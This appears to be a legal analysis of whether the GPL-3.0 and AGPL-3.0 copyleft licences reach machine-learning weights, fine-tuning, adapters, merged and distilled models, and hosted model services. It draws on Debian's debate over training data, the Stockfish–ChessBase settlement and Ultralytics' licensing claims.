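By April 2026 the Foundation had made its list of what users need more specific. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the list as including complete training inputs, training settings, the trained model and the software's source code. These are criteria for calling an application free, and the wording of GPL-3.0 has not changed since 2007.

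### Debian's debate

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, has to decide which models it can distribute. Its Free Software Guidelines, on which Perens based the Open Source Definition, require source code for everything in the main part of its archive. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed that a model under a free licence would not meet the guidelines if its publisher had withheld the original training data or the training program (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2025). Eight other developers seconded the proposal. According to its appendix, some of the excluded models might satisfy the OSI's definition.

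Much of the discussion on Debian's mailing lists concerned the preferred form for modification. Ott (2025) wanted every model in the main archive to come with the data needed to reproduce it. Allbery (2025) pointed out that Debian had not previously applied its source requirement to training data, and was no longer sure this was right. Stefano Zacchiroli considered closed data "less nasty" than closed code. A reply to him, *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), noted that Debian is unusual in applying its guidelines to everything it ships. Many other distributions apply such rules only to executable code and accept, for example, a free game with nonfree artwork.

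The proposal also met practical objections. One message, *General Resolution* (2025), gives the cost of hosting raw data as a main argument against it. Another appendix, Debian's *Independence Utopia*, admits that volunteers cannot easily train large models, whereas a single programmer could write an early free program. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* is more hopeful and says that hardware is now powerful enough to rebuild language models repeatedly.

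Whether training data is useful to someone who wants to change a model depends partly on the model's size. A volunteer could retrain a small spam filter overnight and might well prefer its data to its weights. Few people could retrain a model that took months to train on thousands of processors. The same GPL definition of source code could reasonably require data for the filter but only weights for the large model, and the answer could change as computing gets cheaper.

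Zhou withdrew the proposal, and Debian did not vote on it. In August 2026, Debian voted on a different AI question, whether its contributors may use AI tools in their work. The winning option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits such tools. It does not cover the data behind the models that Debian distributes, so that question remains open.

### Stockfish and ChessBase

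One dispute over a GPL program with a neural network has reached a court. Stockfish, a free chess engine under GPL-3.0, searches through possible moves and uses a small neural network to judge the resulting positions. In February 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling an engine called Fat Fritz 2. VandeVondele, who maintained Stockfish, wrote in *Statement on Fat Fritz 2* that the engine was Stockfish with a few changed lines of code and new network weights, which ChessBase treated as proprietary. He complained that ChessBase had released the matching program code only after an explicit notice of violation, and had not released the weights at all.

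The original version of Fat Fritz 2 combined the network with the engine so that the network was unusable elsewhere. In an interview reproduced in a forum thread on Lichess, a free chess site, ChessBase's Matthias Wüllenweber later called this "a clear violation" and said that the company had fixed it immediately. Chessprogramming wiki's *Fat Fritz* (2022) records that ChessBase moved the network into a separate file after the complaint. A replacement network was publicly available, but it played worse than the one customers had bought.

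Moving the network mattered because of how the GPL treats combined works. In the GNU Project's view, modules in the same executable file are definitely parts of one program, and the GPL then covers all of it. A program that an interpreter reads is "just data", and the interpreter's licence does not extend to it. A network in its own file looks more like data, but an engine may be unable to play properly without it. Free-software developers had met this problem long before it arose for neural networks. *GPL for documentation?* (2005), a message on a Debian list, expresses uncertainty about whether a GPL dictionary was part of the word processor that used it or only data.

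Two leading Stockfish developers, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, terminated ChessBase's licence and sued in Munich over Fat Fritz 2 and another engine, Houdini 6. *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim* reports that at a hearing in July 2022 the judge confirmed that the developers could terminate the licence and asked the parties to try to settle. They settled on 7 November 2022.

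Stockfish's developers say ChessBase infringed their licence by giving customers neither the text of the GPL nor the corresponding source code of the two programs. Under the settlement, ChessBase stopped distributing products that contained Stockfish for one year, after which the developers would restore its licence. ChessBase also agreed to appoint a free-software compliance officer, list its products that contain free software on a public website, and credit Stockfish. Any neural networks it offers for use with Stockfish must be under the GPL or a compatible licence. ChessTech's *Chessbase won't have Stockfish for a year* (2022) reports that Stockfish's developers sought no damages and that each side paid its own legal costs.

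ChessBase made its promise about networks in a negotiation, so the promise does not establish that the GPL would have required the same thing. The court never ruled on whether the weights were part of the licensed program or what their source code was. The university's case also differs from this one because the company in example (c) starts from the university's own weights, whereas ChessBase's network was new and the GPL could apply to it only through the engine's code.

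The case does show what one group of GPL developers thought they were entitled to. Stockfish publishes the data for its own engine as well as the code. Yet VandeVondele complained about the missing program code and weights, and neither his statement nor Stockfish's account of the settlement includes a request for the chess positions used to train ChessBase's network.

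## Which machine-learning activities a software licence reaches

The duty to supply source code arises only when someone conveys a work that the licence covers. GPL-3.0 does not name any machine-learning activities, and Duan and colleagues conclude that a licensee can turn a GPL model into a closed one "without violating any terms". They are right about some activities, but the licence's general wording reaches others, provided that copyright protects the weights.

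### The tests in GPL-3.0

The Free Software Foundation defined "modify", the central term of GPL-3.0, in terms of copyright law rather than programming. To modify a work is to "copy from or adapt all or part of the work" in a way that needs copyright permission, other than by making an exact copy. The result is a work "based on" the original. The original and everything based on it are "covered works", and the licence's conditions apply to anyone who conveys one.

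GPL-3.0 can cover a machine-learning activity without naming it. The licence doesn't mention translating a manual into French, but a translation is a modified version because the translator needs the author's permission. Whether fine-tuning or merging a model also produces a modified version depends on whether copyright law requires permission for it.

What counts as a derivative work can vary between countries and is often unclear even for ordinary programs. Guidance from ifrOSS, a German institute for open-source law, treats the line between a derived and an independent component as a judgment call (*When does independently developed software have to be licensed under the GPL?*). *GNU General Public License and the Distribution of Derivative Works* (Välimäki, 2005) already discussed plug-ins, device drivers and web services.

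Three provisions limit how far the licence extends:

- Section 2 gives unlimited permission to run the unmodified program. People may also change a covered work and run the result without conditions, as long as they do not convey it.
- The same section covers a program's output only if the output, "given its content, constitutes a covered work".
- Section 5 exempts an "aggregate", in which the GPL work sits beside separate and independent works on the same disk or in the same download. The other works must not be "by their nature extensions of the covered work", and nobody may have combined them with it into a larger program.

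AGPL-3.0 has the same wording on all of these points.

### Fine-tuning and quantisation

Whether a software licence reaches fine-tuning depends on the word "adapt". The company copies the university's weights and then changes them in many small steps. A weight of 0.0312 might become 0.0309, so the fine-tuned model keeps the pattern of the original weights, and most of what it can do comes from the original model. The company could argue that nothing the university published is left because almost every number has changed, but brightening a photograph also changes every pixel, and the result is still an adaptation of the photograph.

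If copyright covers weights at all, fine-tuning is therefore about as clear a case as editing a program. The case becomes less clear if the company trains for so long, on so much new data, that the weights no longer resemble the university's. Copyright law has no fixed threshold for how different they must be.

In example (c), the company ships its fine-tuned weights inside a phone app. It must license those weights under GPL-3.0, state that it changed them and when, and supply their source, though it is unclear what counts as source for a model. Encrypting the file would give the company little legal protection, because under section 3 anyone who conveys a GPL work gives up the legal power to stop people from breaking the encryption when they exercise their rights under the licence. A manufacturer that sold phones with the app preinstalled would usually also have to tell owners how to install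 modified weights.

The company's case for keeping the rest of the app closed is stronger, but not certain. Section 5 requires anyone who conveys a modified version to license "the entire work, as a whole" under the GPL, so the answer depends on whether the app and the weights are one work. If the company builds the weights into the app's executable file, the GNU Project would regard them as parts of one program. If the app reads the weights from a separate file in a standard format and could load another translation model instead, the app and weights are more like a music player and a song that comes with it. An app that cannot work without this model falls between these two cases.

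Quantisation is the activity that the GPL most clearly covers. The licence's definition of "modify" excludes exact copies, but a model rounded from 16 bits per weight to 4 is not an exact copy. The definition includes copying from a work as well as adapting it, so quantisation counts even if rounding adds nothing creative and therefore creates no new work. A mechanical, lower-quality reproduction still needs permission, just as saving someone's photograph as a smaller JPEG does.

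Complying is also easy. If the 16-bit weights are the source of the 4-bit file, section 6 allows the uploader to link to a copy of them on someone else's server. The uploader must give clear directions to the source and remains responsible for keeping it available. A hobbyist who shares a 4-bit version of the university's model needs to provide little more than the licence text, a notice of the change and a working link.

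### An adapter shipped alone

Example (d), where the company sells only an adapter, is the hardest of the five. A LoRA adapter adds a correction *BA* to the university's weights *W*, and the company's file contains *B* and *A* but no part of *W*.

The university's best argument comes from section 5, whose conditions apply to anyone who conveys a modified version or only "the modifications to produce it". An adapter fits the second description almost literally, because adding *BA* to *W* produces the modified model. The company also trained the adapter by running examples through *W*, and the adapter is useless without *W*.

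An argument about plug-ins, small programs that a larger program loads while it runs, also supports the university. In *Plug-ins and the GPL*, Stallman (1998), who founded the Free Software Foundation, regarded such a plug-in as an extension that becomes part of a combined program, to which the GPL applies as a whole.

The company can answer that a licence may attach conditions only to acts that need permission. The licence's phrase about modifications cannot extend copyright to a file that contains nothing copied from the university.

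Two American cases about video games show where the limit of a derivative work might lie. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), an appeals court considered the Game Genie, a device that replaced values passing from a game cartridge to the console, for example to give the player extra lives. The court held that the device did not create a derivative work, because it did not incorporate the game. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the same court ruled against a company selling extra levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, but they described new scenes in its story in detail. An adapter is more like the Game Genie, because it changes numbers during a computation and doesn't continue a story.

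Stallman's argument also concerns the combined program, and in example (d) the customers combine the two files. Section 2 lets them do that privately without conditions. Since they infringe nothing, the university would struggle to hold the company responsible for helping them infringe.

The exception for aggregates does not help either side here, because it deals with works distributed together. If the company put the adapter and the university's weights in one download, the exception would still not apply, because an adapter is by its nature an extension of the model it corrects. The GPL would then very probably cover the whole package. The GPL would also apply if the company added *BA* to *W* itself and shipped the sum, because the sum is a fine-tuned model. The customer gets practically the same translations in every case, but the company's duties depend on who does the addition.

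The university faces the same risk with full fine-tuning as with LoRA. A company can fine-tune all the weights, subtract the originals and ship only the differences. Vicuna's developers released their chatbot, which was based on Meta's Llama, this way in 2023 because Meta's terms did not let them pass on the Llama weights. A file of differences contains none of the original weights, whereas a software patch often includes a few lines of the original program around each change, which the program's owner can cite as copied material. If the GPL does not cover such files, a company can use this method to avoid sharing any fine-tuned model, though the customer has a larger download and must add the differences to the original weights.

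The company in example (d) can probably keep its adapter private. This conclusion is much less certain than the one for fine-tuned weights, because the phrase about modifications closely describes an adapter and no court has applied it to one. The company would weaken its position if its app fetched the university's weights automatically, since "convey" includes propagation that enables other people to make copies.

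Apache-2.0 is clearer about adapters. Its definition of derivative works excludes works that "remain separable from" the original, as an adapter stored in its own file does.

### Merged models and mixtures of experts

Whether the licence covers merging two models by averaging their weights again depends on the words "copy from or adapt all or part". Each number in the merged file usually differs from the corresponding number in either original model, but it is calculated from both.

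The GPL's exception for aggregates does not cover model averaging, even though researchers call it "aggregation" when many devices each train a copy of a model and a server combines the results. In the GPL, an aggregate is a collection whose parts stay separate. Duan and colleagues also conclude that the exception does not apply, because averaging mixes the models in a way that is difficult to undo.

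An equal merge of the university's model with another is therefore very probably a covered work. This becomes less certain as the university's share falls. If its weights contribute 2% of each weight in the merged model, a court might find that too little of them remains for the licence to cover the result.

When a company merges a GPL-3.0 model with another model, the licences of both apply to the result. If the other model is under Apache-2.0, the company can release the merged model under GPL-3.0. A GPL-3.0 model can also be merged with an AGPL-3.0 one, because each licence has a clause that permits it. But if the other model's licence forbids commercial use or certain purposes, nobody can lawfully distribute the merged model, because the GPL bars extra restrictions. Chae and colleagues identify this bar as the particular problem with copyleft licences, given how many kinds of work people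 derive from a model.

A mixture of experts is a model with several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that chooses which blocks process each piece of text. Developers usually train these models as a whole, so the parts have the same owner. But people also assemble them by copying blocks from several fine-tuned versions of an existing model into one file and adding a router.

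The main issue here is whether the aggregate exception applies. The company could argue that it does, because the university's blocks sit unchanged beside the others and anyone can extract them. However, the exception does not cover works combined into "a larger program". The blocks operate as a single model when the router sends successive words of one sentence to different experts and each layer works on the results of the layer before. The GPL therefore very probably covers the whole model.

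If a separate program reads each request and passes it to one of several complete models, each in its own file, the university's model keeps its licence, but the licence probably does not extend to the others.

Duan and colleagues' software for analysing licences puts mixtures of experts in its category for including a work whole and unmodified, along with the software terms "link" and "aggregate". These two terms have opposite consequences under the GPL, at least in the Free Software Foundation's view. Linking a program to a GPL library creates a combined work that the GPL covers as a whole, whereas including a GPL program in an aggregate does not extend the licence to the other works.

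### Distillation and generated text

The rule about output decides example (e), where the company trains a smaller model on translations from the university's model. The company's position is strong at every step:

1. The company runs the unmodified model, which section 2 permits without limit.
2. The translations contain no part of the weights, so they are not covered works.
3. The company trains the smaller model on those translations. None of the university's numbers enter it, so it is not "based on" the university's model.

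Copyright does not protect what a program does, so it does not help the university that the small model closely imitates the large one and saved the company most of the work of building a translator. Distillation automates a kind of imitation similar to that in a 2012 case at the EU's Court of Justice, where a company had studied a rival's statistics program by running it and had then written its own program to behave the same way. The court held that copyright in a program does not extend to its functionality.

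Some developers record the probability that the large model assigns to each possible next word, not just the text it produces. These probabilities give the small model more information about the large one, but they are still outputs of the large model, not a copy of its weights.

The answer changes if the small model starts from parts of the large one. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, started as a copy of every second layer of the original and was then trained to imitate it. BERT's licence was Apache-2.0, so this caused no difficulty. If the company did the same with the university's model, it would have copied part of a GPL work, and whatever obligations it has for fine-tuned weights would apply here too.

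The name "distilled" can therefore mislead. According to Chae and colleagues, the distilled models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are under the MIT licence but remain subject to the terms of the models they build on. Those terms still apply because the distilled models started from the earlier models' weights.

When a developer distils a large model using only its outputs, the resulting small model is outside GPL-3.0, whether or not copyright covers the large model's weights. This is the clearest case of an activity the GPL doesn't reach. Chae and colleagues list models distilled from outputs among the cases where the scope of derivative works is uncertain, but for GPL-3.0 that overstates the doubt.

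Contract law is the remaining way a licence might reach distillation. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, one participant argues that people who download a model could agree to share any model they distil from it, even if copyright doesn't cover the outputs. Someone who used the model only through a programming interface might never have seen the licence, and would not be bound. Proving that one model was distilled from another would also be expensive.

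Even for a company that downloaded the model, this theory works only if the licence has a term about distillation, and GPL-3.0 has none. Section 9 also lets anyone run a program without accepting the licence, so running millions of translations would not count as agreeing to it. The university cannot simply add its own term, because recipients may remove further restrictions. Under GPL-3.0, the company can sell its small model as its own. Some newer licences do have clauses on distillation.

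The same rule applies to a company that sells the translations themselves. Language models do not normally output their weights, so a translated contract contains the client's text in another language and nothing of the university's model. Some other programs do include part of their own code in their output. Bison, a GNU tool that writes code for reading structured text, copies some of its code into the files it produces, and its developers added an exception to its licence so that people could use those files freely.

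Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. If a publisher released its training texts under the GPL as part of the same work as the model, a long repeated passage could be a covered work. The university kept its texts private and never licensed them, so if its model repeats one, whoever owns that text could object under ordinary copyright law. For nearly all generated text, the company can be confident that it owes the university nothing.

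### Models made with AGPL training software

Obligations can come from the licence on the training program as well as the licence on the starting model. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) suggests that if the data, model or training code behind a system is under a strong copyleft licence, the system arguably has to be under a compatible licence too. This treats all three inputs alike, although what remains of each in the resulting system is very different.

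The most prominent test of the claim about training code involves Ultralytics, a company that makes software for training YOLO models, which find objects in images. It publishes the software under AGPL-3.0 and sells a separate licence to customers who do not want to follow those terms. Ultralytics' *License YOLO* states that AGPL-3.0 covers both the training code and the models it produces, even if users train a model from scratch on their own images and use it only internally. According to the company, these users must publish their whole project or buy a licence.

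The output rule is a serious obstacle to this position. A model trained from scratch is output, a file that the software writes when someone runs it. It begins as random numbers, and the user's images determine most of what it becomes. It does not contain the program that trained it, just as compiled programs do not contain their compiler. People often use GCC, a compiler under the GPL, to build proprietary software.

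The proposal in Debian's 2025 discussion of training data used the same comparison. It matched training data with the source code of a text editor, training software with GCC, and the trained model with the finished editor. The comparison was meant to show that training data is source code. If it is right, it also means that a licence on the training software does not extend to the model.

Ultralytics itself applies the output rule to its software's automatic image labelling. A reply on the company's forum, *Auto_annotate and agpl*, says that the labels are outputs and not derived works, so AGPL-3.0 does not cover them. The same software produces both labels and weights from the user's images, so it is hard to see why the weights should be a derived work if the labels are not.

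The company's chief executive, Glenn Jocher, gave a reason in comments reproduced in *Ultralytics YOLO のライセンス*, a Japanese developer's article. He wrote that the company sees weights "more as a derivative of the software", while others see them as data. He acknowledged that the interpretation depends on the country and context, and advised users to consult their own lawyers.

Ultralytics' best legal argument would be that the finished model contains something the company's programmers wrote. That could be the layout of the network, since the saved model has the layers and sizes they chose. But this claim would be weak, because much of the layout is a method of processing images, and copyright does not protect methods. A model trained from scratch with unmodified Ultralytics software is therefore probably not a covered work.

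With many users, Ultralytics can reach much the same result without showing that training software passes its licence on to models. Someone who starts from the weights that Ultralytics publishes has fine-tuned an AGPL model, so the company's claim is as good as the university's in example (c). Someone who ships the Ultralytics package inside a product to run the model conveys AGPL code, whatever the status of the weights.

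The company's guidance also goes beyond the licence on publication. A customer planning to install a system on a client's own computers asked whether giving the client the full source code would be enough. The company answered in *YOLOv11 AGPL License for On-Premises Use* that the code and the trained weights must be public. The licence does not require publication. Anyone who conveys a program must offer the source to its recipients, who may then choose whether to publish it. Purely internal use creates no duty to publish either.

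Ultralytics' paid licence is more explicit about trained models than AGPL-3.0 is. An older version defined the licensed software to include "trained models" that the company kept in its public repositories and supplied to the customer. AGPL-3.0 has no such definition, and a copyright holder cannot add one by publishing its own interpretation. A contract can use any definition that both sides accept.

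Ultralytics's reading of AGPL-3.0 still affects what people do. Microsoft publishes a package for wildlife researchers under the MIT licence, but Microsoft's *License* page says that one of the models, MegaDetectorV5, is not for closed-source commercial use with updated Ultralytics packages, because its makers trained it with Ultralytics software. Roboflow's *Why AGPL-3.0 Is a Risk for Computer Vision Teams* says that reasonable engineers and lawyers disagree about whether the licence covers such weights. Roboflow sells computer-vision tools and benefits if customers worry about AGPL-3.0. Ultralytics benefits if they buy its paid licence, which can cost a business less than settling the legal question.

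### Models trained on GPL code

A model's training data can also include GPL programs. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) reported that most popular code models of the time were trained on open-source code, some of it copyleft, and that only InCoder's developers tried to exclude copyleft code. The paper describes publishing a model trained on copyleft code without using the same licence and including the copyright notice as a clear violation.

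The GPL applies to a model trained on GPL code only if the model copies from or adapts that code. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) reports that no court had yet held that a model must be under the GPL because its training data included GPL code.

The main lawsuit concerns Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, complaining that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the notices its licences require. The trial court dismissed many of their claims but, as Terms.Law notes, allowed a claim for breach of the open-source licences to proceed. In 2024 it dismissed a separate claim about removing copyright information, and the programmers took that ruling to a federal appeals court. The case is mainly about the code Copilot outputs, so it may never resolve what licence the model itself should have.

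European courts disagree on the more basic question of whether weights can contain a copy of training material. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that they can, because training compresses the data into the weights. On this view, the weights may contain a copy or an adaptation of an individual work, depending on how heavily training compressed it.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the English High Court rejected Getty's claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs. Stability had trained the model abroad and then brought it into the United Kingdom. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright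 questions*.

In the same month as the High Court's judgment, a Munich court reached a different conclusion in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text was spread across many numbers. The judgment was not final when the court issued it.

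GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. Because people could get songs back out of Suno's model, the court found that it had memorised them.

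Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model that recites a GPL function on request contains a copy of it, so anyone who distributes the weights also distributes the function. This reasoning covers only memorised code, so it gives no claim to a programmer whose code influenced the weights slightly but cannot be recovered from them. In the United States, fair use could also excuse the copying. The developer would then need no permission, and so would not have modified the code under the GPL's definition.

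Even a programmer who won an infringement claim would not automatically get the model released under the GPL, because the usual remedies are damages and an order to stop infringing. The developer could settle by releasing the model under the GPL, but could also remove the function or withdraw the model.

### Whether the silence is deliberate

GPL-3.0 does address inference and output. It expressly allows anyone to run the program and expressly excludes most output from its terms. GPL-2.0, published in 1991, had similar provisions. They follow from the Free Software Foundation's first principle, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, which its supporters call freedom 0. Under that principle, a word processor would not be free software if its licence controlled the letters people wrote with it.

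People who review open-source licences still defend this principle for models. A draft licence discussed on an OSI mailing list required users to attach a notice to a model's outputs. In that discussion, the lawyer Carlo Piana argued that the maker of a program or a model should not control its output, because that would restrict how people use it (quoted in Berkus, 2025, *Notice requirement for model output*).

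In a reply that Berkus also quotes, Moming Duan, who wrote the draft, said that a model is not like an editor because developers routinely extract knowledge from one model to improve another, and the second can outperform the first. Duan wanted people to credit a model when they build datasets from its output.

Duan is right that model output differs from the output of ordinary software, since a company can use translations to build a translation model but can't build a word processor from the letters people write with it. The people who drafted GPL-3.0 in 2007 chose to leave output free, but they probably did not consider that it could be used this way.

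It isn't obvious that they would have chosen differently. The GNU Project began by writing programs that behaved like those of Unix, a proprietary operating system, without copying their code. A rule that let owners control imitations of what their software does would have threatened the project. The main change since then is that imitation takes much less work. Replacing Unix took programmers years, while the company in example (e) needs only several million machine translations and some computing time.

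## Offering a model as an online service

GPL-3.0 also places no conditions on hosting, and this omission was deliberate. In examples (a) and (b), the company keeps the university's model on a server and sells translations, so it has no obligations under GPL-3.0. The Free Software Foundation wrote AGPL-3.0 to close this gap, but designed it for web applications, and a file of weights has no user interface.

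### Why hosting is not conveying

GPL-3.0's source-code duties depend on "conveying" a work. Conveying is a form of "propagating", which the licence defines as doing anything with a work that would infringe copyright without permission, except running it or changing a private copy. To remove any doubt about servers, the Free Software Foundation added a sentence saying that interaction through a network, "with no transfer of a copy, is not conveying".

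Customers in examples (a) and (b) receive only translations, so the company conveys nothing to them. The fine-tuned model in (b) is a covered work, but section 2 allows private modification without conditions, so the company does not have to share its new weights or mention the university.

GPL-3.0 allows hosting without conditions, but copyright law does not require a licence to do so. Putting a model on a server means copying it, and copyright reserves copying to the copyright owner. If copyright protects the weights, a licence can therefore at least try to make hosting conditional. US law lets the owner of a copy of a program make the further copies needed to run it, but people often dispute whether someone who downloads a licensed file owns that copy.

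Most companies rent their servers, which complicates matters slightly. When the company in (b) uploads its fine-tuned weights to a cloud provider, the provider receives a copy, so the company has conveyed a covered work. Section 2 has an exception for this, which also covers contractors who modify a work for a client. It applies if:

- the company hands over the work only so that the provider can modify it for the company or supply facilities for running it;
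- the provider acts exclusively on the company's behalf and under its direction and control;
- their contract stops the provider from copying the company's own material for other purposes;
- the company follows the GPL for any material whose copyright it does not control.

The last condition is awkward for a fine-tuned model because every weight mixes the university's work with the company's. Giving the provider the licence text and a link to the original weights would probably satisfy the condition.

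An ordinary contract for rented processors can meet these conditions. A shared catalogue, where the provider offers the company's model to all its own customers, would not, because the provider would be running the model partly for itself. In that case the company would have to give the provider the source, but neither would owe it to the model's users. A provider could also fine-tune the university's model for the company on its own machines and never hand over the result, so nobody outside the provider would receive a copy.

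### A gap the drafters knew about

In the late 1990s, firms called application service providers began renting out access to programs over the internet. GPL-2.0 required them to share source code only if they distributed a program, so they could keep their improvements to GPL programs secret. Free-software developers called this the application service provider loophole.

Affero Inc. published the first licence aimed at the loophole, the *Affero General Public License v1.0*, in March 2002 with the Free Software Foundation's permission. It is a version of the GPL with an added section 2(d) on use over a network. If the program someone received let network users download its source code, that person could not remove this feature from a modified version. The section applied only if the original author had built the feature, which is easy in a web application and impossible in a file of weights.

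The Foundation considered bringing this idea into GPL-3.0. The second discussion draft, dated 27 July 2006 and compared with GPL-2.0 in FSFE's *The changes between GPLv2 and draft 2 of GPLv3*, would have let authors add a network requirement to their own programs. Companies that ran free software on servers, some of their suppliers and a number of developers objected even to the option. The Foundation dropped it in the next draft and put the requirement in a separate licence, AGPL-3.0, which it published in November 2007, five months after GPL-3.0.

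The preamble to the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0* (2007) describes a gap in the GPL, which lets someone modify a program and give the public access to it on a server "without ever releasing its source code to the public". Linux Pro Magazine reported that the Foundation hoped the new licence would foster communities around network software. The OSI approved the licence in March 2008.

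Publishers who put a model under GPL-3.0 could have chosen AGPL-3.0, which has the network clause. In the October 2024 count of Hugging Face labels, GPL-3.0 was more than three times as common as AGPL-3.0. Some publishers may have wanted to leave hosting unrestricted, but it is at least as likely that many picked a familiar name from a menu.

### Why hosting matters more for models

Most people who want a text editor get a copy, because it runs on any laptop, but large models need far more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The file already uses only about 4.5 bits per weight, so rounding the weights further would not shrink it much. Just holding it in memory takes twenty processors with 80 gigabytes each.

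Sharing a server makes a model much cheaper to run. A processor reads weights from memory for every word it generates, and a single reading can serve many users' requests at once. A busy host spreads the cost of its processors over all its customers, whereas someone running a private copy pays for processors that are idle most of the day. On the day the weights of Moonshot's K3 came out, seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot.

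The developer may need other companies to host its model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies meet the demand. Under a licence like the GPL, those companies could have kept all the revenue and kept any improvements private.

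Businesses that customise open models often run them the same way. A report on Chinese models by the US House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) examined three American companies and found that much use of these models is hard to track. One of them, Airbnb, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American providers' servers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the report's figure of about 80,000 conversations a day for one of Airbnb's assistants. Airbnb's guests and hosts use a modified open-weight model without receiving a copy, like the customers in example (b).

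These cases don't measure how all models are used. Small models are an exception, since many people run them on their own computers, and phone apps like the one in example (c) include the weights. But hosting is common enough to support the complaint by Duan and colleagues that most open-source licences do not cover it. The drafters of GPL-3.0 accepted a gap at the edge of software distribution, but that gap includes the main way people use the largest models.

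### The network clause in AGPL-3.0

The network clause is section 13 of AGPL-3.0. *Reading AGPL* (Mitchell, 2021) sends first-time readers who already know the GPL straight to that section. The section's main sentence applies "if you modify the Program". The modified version must then "prominently offer" its Corresponding Source, free of charge, to all users who interact with it remotely through a network, "if your version supports such interaction".

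Duan and colleagues say that offering software as a service counts as conveying a derivative under AGPL-3.0 and is undefined under GPL-3.0. Both claims are wrong, because the two licences contain the same sentence excluding remote interaction from conveying. AGPL-3.0 adds a separate duty in section 13. If hosting were conveying, a company that hosted an unchanged AGPL model would have to supply its source, but section 13 does not require this.

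#### Whether the host has modified the model

In example (a), the company runs the university's weights unmodified, so AGPL-3.0 requires no more of it than GPL-3.0 does. Adding plain-language instructions, an output filter or a glossary that the server consults does not change the weights either. A company can build a successful product around an AGPL model in these ways without publishing any part of the product.

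Hosts sometimes change a model without meaning to improve it. If the company rounds the weights to 4 bits so they fit on cheaper processors, it has probably modified them, because the rounded file is not an exact copy. It would then have to consider the rest of section 13, though its duty would be small. If the 16-bit file counts as the source, the company can offer its users that file as the university released it.

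Fine-tuning all the weights, as in example (b), is a clear modification if copyright protects them. The company can avoid this by using an adapter. A server can keep the university's matrix *W* and the correction *BA* in separate files, compute *W*x and *B*(*A*x) for each input *x*, and add the results. This gives the same output as a fine-tuned matrix *W* + *BA*, but the server never creates that matrix. Hosts already do this to save money, since one copy of a large model can then serve hundreds of customers, each with a different adapter.

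The company can probably avoid section 13 by using an adapter, because the stored weights remain an exact copy. The university could argue that the company has still adapted the model in substance. But changing numbers during a computation looks more like what the Game Genie did to Nintendo's games, which a US court did not regard as making a derivative work.

The company could also try to avoid section 13 by having someone else do the fine-tuning, since the section applies "if you modify". This plan is weaker, because a contractor who fine-tunes the model exclusively for the company and under its direction is acting on its behalf, and a court would probably treat the modification as the company's own. An unrelated firm that downloads a fine-tuned model from Hugging Face and hosts it unchanged is in a much better position, because it has modified nothing.

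#### Whether weights support remote interaction

Even if the company has fine-tuned all the weights, it can still argue that the modified version is only a file of numbers, which cannot receive a request or send a reply. A separate server program loads the weights and handles the requests and replies. The instructions that accompany Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* show how separate the model and the server program can be. They list several general-purpose server programs, such as vLLM and SGLang, and starting one takes a single command that includes the model's name.

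The GNU Project's guidance supports the company's position. It applies the clause to programs expressly designed to accept users' requests and send responses over a network, such as mail servers and online games. The clause does not cover a program that happens to run somewhere people can reach it, for example through a remote login. A translation model turns one sequence of tokens into another, and it works the same way on a laptop with no network connection.

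The university can reply that few web applications handle their own connections. Many run behind a general-purpose web server, yet nobody doubts that a forum or an online shop supports remote interaction. Customers send the model text and receive its answer, which is interaction in the ordinary sense. The preamble also supports the university's position. According to it, the licence covers "other kinds of works" as well as software, and its purpose is to make modified source available when the public uses a modified work on a server.

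The comparison is limited because a forum contains pages, forms and buttons that its programmers designed for remote users, even if another program delivers them, while a file of weights has no such features. The file is closer to Ghostscript, an AGPL program that converts documents and can run behind a website without having any network features. The company has the better argument on the wording and the guidance, but no court has decided the point, and a judge who gave more weight to the preamble could reasonably rule for the university.

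The university could improve its position by publishing the model as a complete web application, with a page where people type text and a link to the source. A company that modified and hosted the application would clearly have to offer the source of its modified version. But the company could instead load only the weights into vLLM, which would raise the original question again.

#### Whether the server program must be published too

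The university might instead argue that the company's server program and the fine-tuned weights form one modified work. That combined work supports remote interaction. If the argument succeeded, the company would also have to publish the server program under the AGPL along with the weights.

It is hard to argue that a general-purpose server is part of the same work as the model. vLLM, which is under Apache-2.0, existed independently of the university's model and can run thousands of others. The GNU Project regards what an interpreter reads as only data to the interpreter, and the relation between vLLM and a file of weights is similar. The argument is more plausible for a server that the company wrote for this model alone, with the details of the network built into its code.

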